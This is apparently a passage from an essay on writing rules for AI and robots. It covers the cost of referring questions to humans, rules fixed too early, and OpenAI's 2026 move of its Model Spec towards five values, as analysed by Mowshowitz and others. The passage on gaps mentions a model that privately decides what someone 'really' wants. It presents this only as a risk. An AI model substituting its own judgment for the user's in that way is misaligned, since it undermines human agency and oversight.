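Referral works only if the questions are few and the machine can wait. Across the manufacturer's 1,000 buildings, one divisive trip in 10,000 means four questions a day. If the robots also stop to ask on 1 per cent of ordinary trips, because they can't tell which ones are divisive, that adds about 400 more. At two minutes each, the questions would take over 13 hours a day to answer, and whoever answers them will soon be approving requests without reading them.

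The robot also has to do something while it waits for an answer. If it waits outside, the parent gets what she wanted until someone replies, and if it carries on at walking pace, the manager does. The designers of a referral system therefore still have to agree on what the machine does in the meantime, although they may find that easier than agreeing on the whole rule. In air defence, as Singapore pointed out in Geneva, there may be no time to ask.

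### When settling early makes things worse

The care robot's original rule shows how a group can settle a question too soon. The principle "Respect the person's autonomy" would have let a human carer help someone who was unconscious. The robot's more precise rule did not allow this, because its writers had been thinking of a person who could reply. If the formal check had missed the problem, the robot would have applied the rule to every unconscious person it found.

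The calculation about waiting therefore needs correcting, because it assumed that settling the rule prevents the whole loss. Suppose the tenants know so little about the robot that a rule written today would prevent only half the loss. At p = 0.63, settling now would save them 31.5 instead of 63, but it would cost 35. They would do better to wait, or to run the robot at night for a month and then write the rule.

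Clients on Upwork don't know everything they want at the start either. Li and colleagues searched the real conversations behind their tasks for requirements missing from the first request. On average, 69 per cent of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation's duration. An early discussion is therefore worth having, but a specification that nobody could revise afterwards would have left out the rest.

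Armesto and Kolb warn against building a routine into a model before its rules are stable, because the agent may then keep following an approval procedure that the institution has abandoned. They would allow building in a routine only if it is frequent, stable and easy to monitor, and only if people can reverse or contain the errors. A written rule is easier to correct if someone has the job of reviewing it.

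### OpenAI's move towards judgment

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI chose to rely less on detailed rules and reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, had described the Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior", but the Spec is written in ordinary English and is not a formal specification that a verifier could check.

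OpenAI justifies the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* by arguing that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't address the situation. This reasoning is close to Crootof's argument that a broad term can cover weapons nobody has invented yet. OpenAI isn't using broad wording to win consent, as a diplomat would, because it writes the Spec itself and needs no other party's signature.

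The change is smaller than it may sound. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), most of the detailed guidance that OpenAI retired was about style, and the company added guidance on how to use context, support people's agency and control side effects. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the red lines had not changed, and that the new Spec was much like the old one in philosophy and practice.

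Mowshowitz disagreed with OpenAI about what counts as style. The old Spec had sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, which OpenAI removed or played down as style guidance. Mowshowitz considers loving humanity a value that deserved more prominence. People can agree to leave out the details and still disagree about what counts as a detail. The congressional drafters drew a similar line when they left implementation to agencies and tried to keep the major policy questions for themselves.

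The update made the guidance on side effects more detailed but also easier to override. The principle about controlling and communicating side effects used to be at the root level, which only OpenAI can alter. It is now at the user level, so a user can explicitly tell the model to set it aside.

OpenAI knows that a model might fill gaps with its own interpretation. The Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a literal-minded model fails in cases people did not anticipate, but also that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should raise overlooked consequences and help users reflect, without treating its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. Mowshowitz adds that the new Spec tells the model to seek clarification when needed. An assistant in a chat can usually do that, but an agent working overnight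 on a long task may have nobody to ask.

Mowshowitz writes that "few would disagree" with the five values, but they often conflict. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This matters more when a document relies on judgment, because readers and models have to learn from the examples how to weigh the values against each other.

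OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and is exploring new training methods to teach the values. It has also asked members of the public where they disagree with the balance OpenAI has struck. People can answer that more easily about a written rule than about a judgment a model makes separately in each conversation. Outsiders could find some of those judgments by giving the same difficult requests to models trained on the old and new versions of the Spec, much as Zhang and colleagues did with the 2025 Spec.

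Other companies have to make the same choice. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish such documents and have little independent guidance on how to write them.
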